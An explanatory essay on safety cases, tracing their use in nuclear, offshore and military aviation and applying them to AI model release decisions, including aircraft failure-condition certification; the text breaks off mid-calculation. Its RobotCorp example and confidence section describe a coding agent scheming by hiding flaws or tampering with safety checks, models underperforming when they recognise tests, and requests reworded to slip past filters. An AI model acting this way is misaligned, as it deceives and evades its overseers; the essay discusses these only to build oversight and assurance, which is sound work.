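# Safety cases and declared failure conditions in decisions to release AI models

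## What a safety case is and what a model release decides

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it for whoever must decide whether the system may go ahead, such as a regulator or a board of directors. British nuclear operators have written safety cases since the 1960s. Britain's offshore oil operators, railways and armed forces followed in the 1990s, and since 2024 some developers of advanced AI models have made safety cases part of their safety policies.

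*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", the argument explains why the system meets them, the evidence supports the argument, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the argument has to show otherwise. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in which claims are supported by narrower claims and finally by evidence. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong.

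Suppose a nursery wants to let twelve four-year-olds use a paddling pool on summer mornings. Its risk assessment lists what could go wrong (a child slips under, a child gets in alone, the water makes someone ill), estimates how likely and how bad each would be, and sets a precaution against each. Its test report records that the water was 30 centimetres deep on Tuesday and that the gate latched on all twenty tries. Its compliance checklist marks the local rules on fencing and first-aid training as met. A parent could read all of this and still not know whether the children will be safe, because none of the documents explains why these facts would mean that they will be.

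The safety case connects this evidence to a conclusion. In it, the nursery claims that twelve four-year-olds can use the pool safely on weekday mornings with two adults in the water. It argues that a child can drown there only if no adult is within reach, which can happen if a child slips through the gate outside pool hours or if both adults look away during them. The gate test is evidence that the first won't happen, and the staff rota is evidence that the second won't. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can question a specific step, for example by asking what happens when one of the adults carries a crying child indoors. The risk assessment could easily miss that problem, because it pairs each danger with its own precaution, and the second adult is the precaution for several dangers at once. The safety case also stops applying if the nursery brings thirty children or fills the pool to a metre.

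The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, gives much the same reason for wanting more than a risk assessment. Its *Air System Safety Cases* requires a safety case for every aircraft on the military register, or on its way there, because a simple risk assessment does not show how the risks of a complex system add up and interact. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat the risk assessment as the foundation of the safety case, and they warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case has been reduced to a bureaucratic exercise in confirmation. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in the consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), reminds inspectors that producing a safety case does not make an installation safe; the operator also has to carry out what the case requires.

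### Following rules and showing safety

Under prescriptive regulation, the regulator sets technical requirements, such as a pool fence 1.2 metres high, and the operator shows that it has met them. Under goal-setting regulation, the regulator sets only the result, such as that no child reaches the water without an adult. The operator then chooses how to achieve that result and shows that its methods work. Safety cases are mostly found in goal-setting regimes, because an operator that chooses its own methods has to explain why they are enough.

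Under rules, the operator knows in advance what the inspector will ask for, and the inspector can check compliance with a simple measurement. Rules work best where the technology changes slowly and the accidents are familiar. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews six British industries and sets out the usual complaints about rules: operators comply without understanding their risks, and technical requirements can hold back new designs. Goal-setting also has drawbacks. In many of the industries reviewed, nobody had clearly defined what makes a safety case acceptable, and a thinly staffed regulator then has to judge a different argument every time.

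A goal also needs a standard. Under British law, operators must reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", a test that dates from a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. The operator must take a precaution unless the money and effort required would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test is attractive because it adapts to circumstances, but it leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

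### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

The British approach began with a 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. Parliament passed a licensing law in 1959 and revised it in the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Sujan and colleagues date the first use of safety cases in British industry to the 1965 Act. Under the Act, the regulator attaches conditions to each site's licence, which today typically carries 36 standard ones. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) explains that most of these conditions set goals and leave the operator to work out suitable arrangements. Condition 23(1) requires an adequate safety case.

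The offshore industry adopted the method a generation later, after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, an explosion on this North Sea platform, run by the oil company Occidental, started a series of fires that destroyed it and killed 167 men. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, presented the findings of Lord Cullen's public inquiry to the House of Commons in November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Cullen traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, and Occidental had been successfully prosecuted over some of them, but the inspection system put too little emphasis on how the company managed safety. Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that every operator should write a safety case, and that no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its safety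 case.

Frank Dobson, replying for the opposition, quoted Cullen's judgement that the inspectors were "inadequately trained, guided and led". Piper Alpha therefore tested poor inspection as much as it tested prescriptive rules, and it does not clearly show that setting goals works better. Cullen himself thought the new regime would still need some detailed rules.

The new regulations took effect in May 1993, and after 30 November 1995 nobody could lawfully operate an installation in British waters without an accepted safety case. The regulator by then was the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the industry's costs at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion and reported general support among managers, along with complaints about paperwork. Nine of the 21 companies surveyed said that the regulations had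 directly influenced how they managed safety; most of the others credited the Cullen report. HSE also saw evidence of a substantial fall in risk, but this evidence was weak because it came from calculations in a limited number of the operators' own safety cases. Two decades later, Sujan and colleagues still found no empirical proof that regulation works better with safety cases than without them. Industries adopted the method because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it unstated.

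### The same end under other names

Buhl and colleagues list aviation and nuclear power among the industries that use safety cases, and parts of both do. British nuclear sites and military aircraft need one. In air traffic management, a service provider writes one when it changes the equipment, staffing or procedures its service depends on. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) then reviews it. Under the CAA's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases*, assessors check, among other things, that the provider can and will make the change as planned, so that the system in service matches the one described in the safety case.

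Manufacturers seeking civil aircraft certification submit safety assessments rather than safety cases. These assessments classify failures by the harm they would cause and show that the worst are extremely rare. An applicant for an American reactor licence submits a safety analysis report, which examines how the plant would withstand a defined set of faults and hazards, called its design basis. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) notes that the British approach differs from that of many regulators abroad. Usage varies even within one regime. The Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) acknowledges that people have used the term "safety case" liberally and inconsistently over the years.

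Sujan and colleagues point out that the airborne side of civil aviation has achieved its extremely low accident rate under a regime that requires no safety cases, so the safety of airliners cannot be cited as proof that safety cases work. For both airliners and reactors, however, someone reasons in writing from evidence to a conclusion about harm, before an authority with the power to refuse approval. Feakins and colleagues add that if AI developers use the name "safety case" without the techniques, the example of the older industries gives them no support.

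### What a developer decides when it releases a model

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A release decision is the choice to give a model to a stated group of users with stated safeguards, or to withhold or withdraw it. Asking only "is the model safe?" leaves the users and safeguards unspecified.

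The developer has to specify which version of the model the decision covers, because further training can change what a model can do and what it refuses, and tests of an earlier version may not hold for a later one. It also has to decide whether to give access to its own staff, a few vetted partners or anyone who signs up. The decision covers tools too, because a model with a web browser, a place to run code and permission to work unattended for hours can do more damage than one that only answers questions in text. To lower the risk from a capable model, the developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen traffic with classifiers (programs that sort permitted requests from forbidden ones), monitor for misuse and limit what each account may do.

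How far a developer can reverse a release depends mainly on where the model's weights are. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. The developer can tighten a filter, close an account or take the model down, but it cannot retrieve malicious code that a user has already saved. With published weights, anyone can download the file, run the model privately and train it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot filter those requests or recall the weights. A safety case for published weights therefore cannot rely on the developer's monitoring, and it must cover whatever other people may later do to the model.

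Buhl and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how such choices become part of the scope. In it, anyone with a free account can use the model through an API, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The case includes a margin for a year's expected progress in prompting and in the software around the model, and for some further training. The developer has to write a new case once progress uses up that margin.

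Feakins and colleagues object to resting so much on the moment of release. In other industries, a safety case starts with the design and lasts until the operator scraps the system. Aircraft are fit to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and a series of test flights without a crash would not be enough. An AI developer chooses its training data and methods long before release. The objection is fair, but it bears more on what the evidence should include than on whether a release decision is needed.

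### Capabilities, domains and thresholds

Much of the evidence for that decision comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. In cybersecurity, evaluators might give the model a program with a hidden flaw and see whether it can break in. In biology, they might ask it to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Evaluators assess each such area, called a domain, separately. A domain can also concern behaviour, such as whether a model deceives the people who use it.

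A capability threshold is a level of ability in one domain at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for all their advanced models, whereas a safety case concerns a single system. The simplest argument for release is that the model falls below the threshold in every domain and so could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Above a threshold, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm.

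An evaluation alone only reports how a model performed on a particular test at a particular time. A model that breaks into a program has shown that it can, but one that fails may only have lacked a tool or a better prompt. The threshold also needs to be justified. According to Buhl and colleagues, a developer must explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough for the planned release, not just show that it followed its own framework.

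Anyone who has to approve such a release faces two questions. The first is whether a method developed for reactors and oil platforms can support the decision when the system is a general-purpose model and most of its users are strangers. The second is whether an aggregate score, a single number computed from results in many tests or domains, can replace separate findings in biology, cybersecurity and other domains. If the nursery averaged its pool's marks for water quality, fencing, staffing and the drain cover, a pool with no drain cover could still score well.

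## How the argument is built and attacked

A safety argument starts from its conclusion, the top claim, which names the system, the use and the standard of safety, as the nursery's claim about its paddling pool does. The writer adds the context, such as which pool and what counts as harm, and the assumptions, which the argument relies on without proving. The writer then breaks the top claim into narrower and narrower claims until a test, a record or a calculation can settle each one.

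Every breakdown also needs a reason why the narrower claims are enough. The nursery's claims about its gate and its staff could both be true, and a child could still drown if the fence had a gap behind the shed. The breakdown therefore depends on a further claim, that the gate is the only way in. Safety engineers call this a warrant or a side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend examining it separately because it is often the main source of the remaining doubt.

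The argument in a safety case rests on evidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby separate what somebody measured from what the measurement means. For example, evaluators may find that a model failed fifty hacking tasks and conclude that it cannot break into a company's network. That conclusion needs its own justification, such as showing that the tasks were realistic and that the model was trying.

### Two ways to draw an argument

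Diagrams of safety arguments usually follow one of two notations. The parts correspond closely, although the names differ.

| Part of the argument | Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) | Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement the writer must show to be true | Claim | Goal |
| Step from a claim to narrower ones | Argument | Strategy |
| Reason why the step works | Side-claim or warrant | Justification |
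| Setting and definitions | A more precise version of the claim | Context |
| Support at the bottom | Evidence | Solution |

Researchers at the University of York developed GSN in the 1990s. In a GSN diagram for the pool, the top goal would lead to a strategy, such as going through every way a child could reach the water alone. The strategy would lead to one goal for each way, and those goals would lead to "solutions", such as the gate test.

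Bloomfield and Rushby use a strict form of CAE that allows only six kinds of step. Decomposition, for example, splits a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, supposedly equivalent thing, as when a developer tests one version of a model and releases a slightly different one. Concretion makes a vague term exact, for instance by putting a figure on "serious harm". The restriction helps reviewers because each kind of step raises a standard question, such as whether the two things in a substitution are equivalent. In either notation, though, a writer can leave out the reason for a step and still produce a diagram that looks complete.

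### A coding agent at a robot company

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft CAE case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. The company wants to speed up its programming with a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 model. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and submits software changes by itself.

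The top claim is that the agent, including any updates to it, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. A concretion defines such harm as a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. The draft allots half of this risk to harm involving human malice and splits the rest equally between mistakes and scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues an objective that conflicts with the company's intentions. The limit for scheming is therefore 1 in 40,000.

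A scheming agent could do harm by hiding a flaw in the product code that runs the robots. It could also act directly on RobotCorp's own systems, for example by diverting money to pay for computing power, altering a supply contract, or interfering with the tools and documents the company uses to check safety. The draft allows the product-code pathway a risk of up to 1 in 40,000, which is the whole allowance for scheming, and gives no figure for the other pathway. Barrett and colleagues note that they have not yet set these allocations, and until they do, the risks in the lower-level claims cannot add up to the figure in the top claim.

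On the product-code pathway, part of the argument is that RobotCorp will catch harmful code before it joins the product. This claim rests on four properties of the company's checks:

- coverage: every change goes through them;
- independence: the checking tools and reviewers do not share blind spots, and the agent cannot alter the tools;
- composition: the company examines changes together, since an agent could spread an attack over several harmless-looking ones;
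- response: on confirming that the agent has schemed, the company suspends it and withdraws its code.

The warrant is that these four properties are enough, provided each meets its target and no two can fail for the same reason.

One defeater challenges that proviso. RobotCorp would choose several automated tools, expecting each to catch what another misses. If they all miss the same defects, together they catch no more than a single tool would. Barrett and colleagues respond with a planned measurement of how much the tools' misses overlap, and with a rule that a tool does not count as independent if the agent helped to build it. Nobody has made the measurement yet, so the defeater remains unresolved.

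Barrett and colleagues answer more fully a defeater about timing, which is that suspending the agent is little use if its code is already in a robot by the time anyone notices a problem. The draft therefore requires the agent's code to pass the checks before it is merged. If the company discovers a problem later, it traces everything the agent has contributed since the last clean version and removes it from every build. Barrett and colleagues concede that suspension does nothing for robots already sold. For those, they rely on physical limits built into the robots and on product recalls, and they record what is left as residual risk.

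Sometimes the best response to a defeater is to give up the claim. The draft took a warrant from a Google DeepMind safety case, which assumed that oversight designed for human employees would work equally well on an AI. No measurement could confirm or refute this, so Barrett and colleagues replaced it with a testable claim that the checks catch a stated share of harmful changes planted by a skilled adversary, without too many false alarms. The change removed four defeaters, all of which had attacked the idea that a human reviewer could outwit the agent.

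### What the trial found

Barrett and colleagues built the RobotCorp case to try out a method for showing that a decision-maker understands the safety case behind a decision. They worry that hurried developers using AI writing tools will produce safety cases that look coherent but that nobody really understands. Under their method, the decision-maker writes down which parts of the case they could defend, which they take on trust and why, and which they do not understand. For each gap, they state whether the decision depends on it. A colleague can then test their understanding, for example by planting an error in the case or asking which claims would weaken if the model changed halfway through the three months.

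Four people spent twelve weeks on the trial, some playing the expert who writes the case and others the executive who has to decide. They began with a plan to use the model throughout RobotCorp but could not make a case for it, so they narrowed the plan to the product development team and added new controls. Finally, they changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. The team also compared its draft with British government guidance on employees who turn against their employer, and found routes to harm that the draft had missed, such as an agent that manipulates staff.

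The draft was far from finished. The team had dealt with only one of the 18 defeaters listed in its summary table, by replacing the claim that defeater attacked. Most of the evidence was still "to be gathered", and nobody had explained where the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from. The team also designed tests of understanding but did not run them on anyone. The trial cannot show that the method improves decisions, because the method's developer supported the team and no second team attempted the same job without the method. It does give an example of critics changing a plan before any money or lives depended on it.

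### How confident a reviewer can be

Suppose that a top claim needs ten narrower claims to be true, and that a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, so that learning whether one is true gives no information about the others, the reviewer can multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 (ten times) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If a safety case rests on ten independent claims and a reviewer is 95% confident in each, there is a 40% chance that at least one is false. That leaves the reviewer 60% confident that all ten are true. If the reviewer is also only 90% sure that the ten claims together are enough to support the conclusion, confidence in the whole argument falls to 54%.

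If a safety case depends on ten claims, each held with 95% confidence, multiplying those figures is invalid when the claims tend to be true or false together. For example, all ten might rest on tests of a model that underperforms whenever it recognises a test. That one cause could make all ten claims false at once, and confidence in the whole case could be as high as 95%. At the other extreme, if no two claims are ever false together, the ten doubts of 5% add up and leave confidence of 50%. A reviewer who does not know how the claims are connected can conclude only that confidence in the whole case lies between 50% and 95%.

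Confidence figures for dependent claims can still be multiplied if each figure assumes that the earlier claims are true. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), in which a developer claims that it will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. To do so, it must detect a new kind of cyber attack, revise its safety case, and then take the system offline. The estimated confidence in these stages is 48%, 81% and 56%. Each later figure assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, so multiplying the three gives the correct overall confidence, about 22%.

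Multiplying confidence is also wrong if two pieces of evidence support the same claim in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a reviewer who is 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident of this from an automated analysis of its source code. If the two methods fail independently, the reviewer should multiply the doubts of 5% and 10% to get 0.5%, which raises confidence to 99.5%.

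For claims that cover separate situations, Bloomfield and Rushby take an average weighted by each situation's share of the risk. Ten equally risky situations at 95% each then give 95%, compared with 60% from multiplication. The average is correct if exactly one of the ten situations will arise. If a system has to survive all ten during its working life, all ten claims must be true, and the average would greatly overstate its safety.

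It is easy to choose the wrong formula for calculating confidence, and many published formulas are unreliable even when people follow the instructions. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a report for NASA, examined twelve methods. They found cases where nine gave implausible results, and they lacked a suitable worked example for challenging the other three. In one case, confidence that the list of hazards was complete dropped from 99.9% to 0.01%, yet calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Several methods could also hide one very weak claim among many strong ones. Only two of the twelve had any empirical support, which consisted of an experiment on 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts.

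Bloomfield and Rushby reply that such calculations come too early. In their approach, first set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), reviewers begin by checking that each claim follows from the ones below it. They then look for defeaters. They must defeat each one, or show that the risk it poses is negligible and accept it as a residual doubt. They must also count the residual doubts, since ten minor ones may be tolerable where a hundred are not. They assign a number only to an argument that passes all these checks. A hazard list that was almost certainly incomplete would have failed at the first stage.

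Reviewers also ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In one illustration with invented figures, correct software passes its tests 98.5% of the time and faulty software passes 33% of the time. A pass is only about three times as likely from correct software as from faulty software, so it should raise a reviewer's confidence only modestly. In the same example, checking beforehand that the specification can be tested properly lowers the pass rate for faulty software to 13%.

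The reply deals with the extreme cases better than with the ordinary ones. In Bloomfield and Rushby's own example, testing alone gives 95% confidence, and adding automated analysis raises it to 99.5%. Their formula then multiplies that figure by the reviewer's confidence in the warrant that the two methods are different enough. If the reviewer is 90% sure of the warrant, the result is 89.5%, which is lower than for testing alone. This cannot be right, because the test result still stands even if the analysis adds nothing. Assurance 2.0 also does not specify how much confidence is enough; *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that practitioners have to set thresholds for themselves. The numbers are most useful for comparing arguments and finding the weak parts of each, which is the use Bloomfield and Rushby mainly recommend. A reviewer should not use a high final figure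 as the reason to approve a release.

### Leveson's objection and the loss of a Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts the safety case method itself in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that confirmation bias will lead people who set out to prove safety to notice the evidence for it and overlook the evidence against it. The bias can also spread to the regulator. Andrew Rae summarised her view in a 2014 exchange on a system safety mailing list, writing that a regulator who reads the case may adopt its writers' way of thinking instead of opposing them.

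Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld replied on the same list that, by that reasoning, the engineers who approve airliner designs should suffer from confirmation bias too. Anyone who checks a product their colleagues want to sell is indeed exposed to it, but a rule that demands a particular test leaves a biased engineer less choice about what to look for. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises, but count confirmation bias among the credible ones.

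One test of the objection is the crash of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire in the air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. Design changes in 1969, 1979 and 1989 had all contributed.

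The Nimrod had a safety case, written between 2001 and 2005. According to the inquiry's account, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team the third, while the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work cost more than £400,000. In a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

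Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called military safety cases of the period "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Leveson describes a very similar problem. Haddon-Cave gave the same warning about Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which the writer starts by putting the desired conclusion at the top of the page. He had seen GSN charts that were yards long and thought their complexity gave false comfort.

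Bias in the search for hazards was only part of the problem. Haddon-Cave reported that 40% of the risks in the Nimrod case, including the fatal one, had not been closed or properly mitigated. The Ministry still accepted the case as complete, during a PowerPoint presentation. Nobody from the base where the Nimrods flew had helped to write the case, and few people there knew it existed. The open risks should have stopped anyone from signing, but the case was signed despite the involvement of an independent adviser. An adviser can be independent of the manufacturer and still fail to challenge its work. Haddon-Cave complained more generally that auditors of military safety cases checked the process rather than the substance.

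The inquiry into the Nimrod crash concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The dangerous pipes and fuel leaks were decades older than the safety case, so the crash does not show that the RAF would have been safer without one. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. The Nimrod safety case did harm by giving false reassurance, the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues now fear in AI.

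### Writing the opposing case

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that their writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the people who fly and maintain an aircraft to have a major role in writing them. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, also argues for changing how people work instead of inventing new notations. His method has them look for ways the system may not be safe.

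Assurance 2.0 makes the search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt an argument, a routine step. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. If the claim is that children can't get through a gate, a child getting through it last week is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that it is false, as when the caretaker tested the gate on a dry day but the wood swells in the rain. Undercutting defeaters matter a great deal for AI evaluations. If a model recognises a test of dangerous skills as a test and then fails it, the failure no longer counts as evidence that the model lacks those skills, though it doesn't show that the model has them.

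Reviewers can also write a counter-case, a full argument for the opposite conclusion. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that the purpose is to reduce confirmation bias by making reviewers actively search for defeaters. A counter-case also connects doubts that the original writers could otherwise answer one at a time. For the Nimrod, reviewers could have argued that the aircraft would catch fire in flight, citing the fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s, the pipes at 400 degrees and the lack of fire suppression in that part of the fuselage. The RAF would then have had to explain why this evidence, taken together, did not support that conclusion.

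When a safety case looks too neat, Barrett and colleagues also suggest asking whether the writers left out awkward facts or glossed over an expert's dissent, and whether the argument holds only because someone drew the system's boundary too narrowly.

A more vigorous search for defeaters is a good but incomplete answer to Leveson. In a 2014 post to the same mailing list, she asked advocates of safety cases for a scientific comparison with the alternatives, which the search does not provide. The search also depends on who does it. A developer's own staff know the system best but have the most to lose from finding a fatal flaw, while outsiders may lack the access to find one. A defeater can prevent an accident only if someone has the authority to withhold approval until it is resolved. The Nimrod's safety case was signed off even though its unresolved risks were already on file.

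## Aircraft certification: failure conditions ranked by severity

Whoever approves a safety case has to decide how much remaining risk is too much. For airliners, the regulator mostly settles this before the manufacturer starts designing. The US rule is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness standards for large aircraft, and Europe has a nearly identical rule with the same number. The rule covers equipment and systems such as the flight controls, hydraulics and electrical supply. The manufacturer has to identify the harmful states those systems could put the aircraft in, rank them by severity, and show that the worst almost never happen.

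### What counts as a failure condition

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines a failure condition as a condition that affects the aircraft, its occupants or other people and is caused or contributed to by one or more failures or errors. A seized pump is only a failure, because one part has stopped working, but it could contribute to a failure condition such as having no wheel brakes on landing. A burst pipe or a mechanic's mistake could also contribute. The phase of flight and the weather matter too, since losing the brakes at the gate is much less dangerous than losing them on a short, wet runway.

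The permitted frequency falls as the effect gets worse:

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency in words | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, an overloaded crew, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ (one in 10 million) |
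| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable, and never from a single failure | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) |

A failure with no effect on safety, such as a dead entertainment screen, has no probability limit. The figure for minor conditions is only a reference, and manufacturers do not have to prove that they meet it.

Regulators disagree about where to draw the lines between the classes. When the FAA revised the rule, Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains that the agency refused because the change would have broken with long practice and with the European definitions. A condition that kills "a relatively small number of persons" can therefore still be classed as hazardous. But the guidance also treats two deaths as "multiple fatalities", which makes a condition catastrophic,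 so the two classes seem to overlap.

The regulation contains the three most severe classes, the permitted frequencies in words, and the ban on single failures. The numbers appear only in the guidance, and a manufacturer may propose another way to show compliance. The FAA does not accept a calculation of 10⁻⁹ as proof that a catastrophic condition is extremely improbable if experience suggests that the condition can occur.

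### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, according to the FAA, British regulators estimated that airliners had a severe accident about once in every million flight hours, and that hazards in the design of their systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. They reasoned that a new aircraft should do no worse:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, for all accidents caused by systems

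This total was hard to use. As EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24*, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, points out, nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it until engineers had analysed every system numerically. The regulators therefore assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, for each catastrophic condition

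EASA calls the assumption of 100 arbitrary, but the assumption is useful because the team designing the brakes can check its own work without waiting for the team designing the autopilot.

After the split, every condition has to meet its own limit. Suppose an aircraft has one catastrophic condition with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour and 99 others at 10⁻¹⁰. They add up to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, a fifth of the original total, but the design still fails until the manufacturer fixes the first condition.

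The FAA also restricts averaging risk over time. If a failure matters only during landing, a manufacturer of long-haul aircraft cannot spread the risk over a ten-hour flight and claim a tenth of it for each hour. The risk during the landing itself has to meet the limit.

Limiting the risk from each failure condition does not limit an aircraft's total risk. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic conditions, all at the limit, would have three times the risk that the British regulators had in mind. Even with 100 conditions and a combined risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours would have about six accidents in its 60 million flight hours.

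The FAA says that its figures are not targets for the accident rate, and that it has kept them since Concorde because safety in service remains acceptable. That record supports the regime as a whole, including the ban on single failures and a great deal of engineering judgement, but it is much weaker evidence that one in a billion is the right number.

### From a list of functions to a finished design

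The work starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft has to do, such as slow down on the runway or hold a chosen altitude, and ask what would happen if it failed to do each one or did it incorrectly. They start early, when they know what a system is for but may not know how they will build it.

In a hypothetical airliner, two computer channels control pitch, the angle of the nose, and either channel can control it alone. The engineers would class the loss of all pitch control as catastrophic, along with a violent wrong command that the pilots cannot override. They might class the loss of one channel, with a clear warning, as major. They also have to consider combinations, because conditions that are minor or major separately can be catastrophic together. For example, a false speed reading is more dangerous when the stall warning has also failed.

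The engineers then examine the proposed design in a preliminary system safety assessment. They determine whether two channels could meet the limit for losing pitch control, and what each channel would have to achieve. Once the design exists, they repeat the analysis with real failure data and test results in a final system safety assessment. Another assessment combines the findings for all the systems to check the aircraft as a whole.

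Engineers can look for the causes of a failure condition in two ways. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they start with a part, such as a valve, and trace the effects of its failure up through the system. In a fault tree, they start with the failure condition and work down to its possible causes. If any one of several events would be enough, they join the events with an "or" and, when the probabilities are small, add them. If all the events have to happen, they join them with an "and" and multiply the probabilities, provided that the events are independent.

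This part of the process resembles a safety argument, except that the regulator has already chosen the standard for the top claim.

### Two channels that fail together

Suppose that each pitch channel fails once in 100,000 flight hours. The aircraft loses pitch control only if both fail, so for a one-hour flight that begins with both working, the fault tree gives:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

That is ten times better than the limit. Now suppose that 1% of failures strike both channels at once, perhaps because they share a cooling fan. The probability of losing both in this way is:

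0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

The design is now a hundred times worse than the limit. Adding a third channel would not help if the same fan cooled it. To pass, the engineers would have to cut shared failures to about one in 10,000. The design also breaks the ban on single failures, because the FAA counts multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

Common-cause analysis is used to find these shared weaknesses, and it has three parts. In zonal safety analysis, analysts go through the aircraft area by area and check whether a fault in one piece of equipment could damage its neighbours. In particular risk analysis, they take an outside event, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or a fire, and trace everything it would damage. In common mode analysis, they check whether the same mistake in design, manufacturing or maintenance could have affected both channels. For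 example, a mechanic who fits the same wrong part to both channels could disable them even if they are at opposite ends of the aircraft.

A backup can also have failed before the aircraft takes off. Suppose two channels each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and failures in one of them go unnoticed until someone checks it. After 1,000 hours without a check, the chance that this channel has failed is about 1%. For the pair to meet the limit, that chance has to stay below one in 10,000, which means checking the channel about every ten hours. The FAA acknowledged that, before the 2024 revision, American rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a hidden failure that one further failure could make catastrophic. The revised rule requires manufacturers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical and limits the risk from those that remain.

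AI developers also face shared failures when they use several safeguards in sequence, as RobotCorp planned to do with its code-checking tools. If a model's refusals and a separate classifier each miss one dangerous request in 100, together they will miss one in 10,000 only if their misses are independent. They may not be, because a request rewritten to get past one may also get past the other.

### Three billion hours without a failure

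It might seem simpler to fly the aircraft for long enough and count the failures. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find out how bad the system could be and still have a 5% chance of a clean run, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

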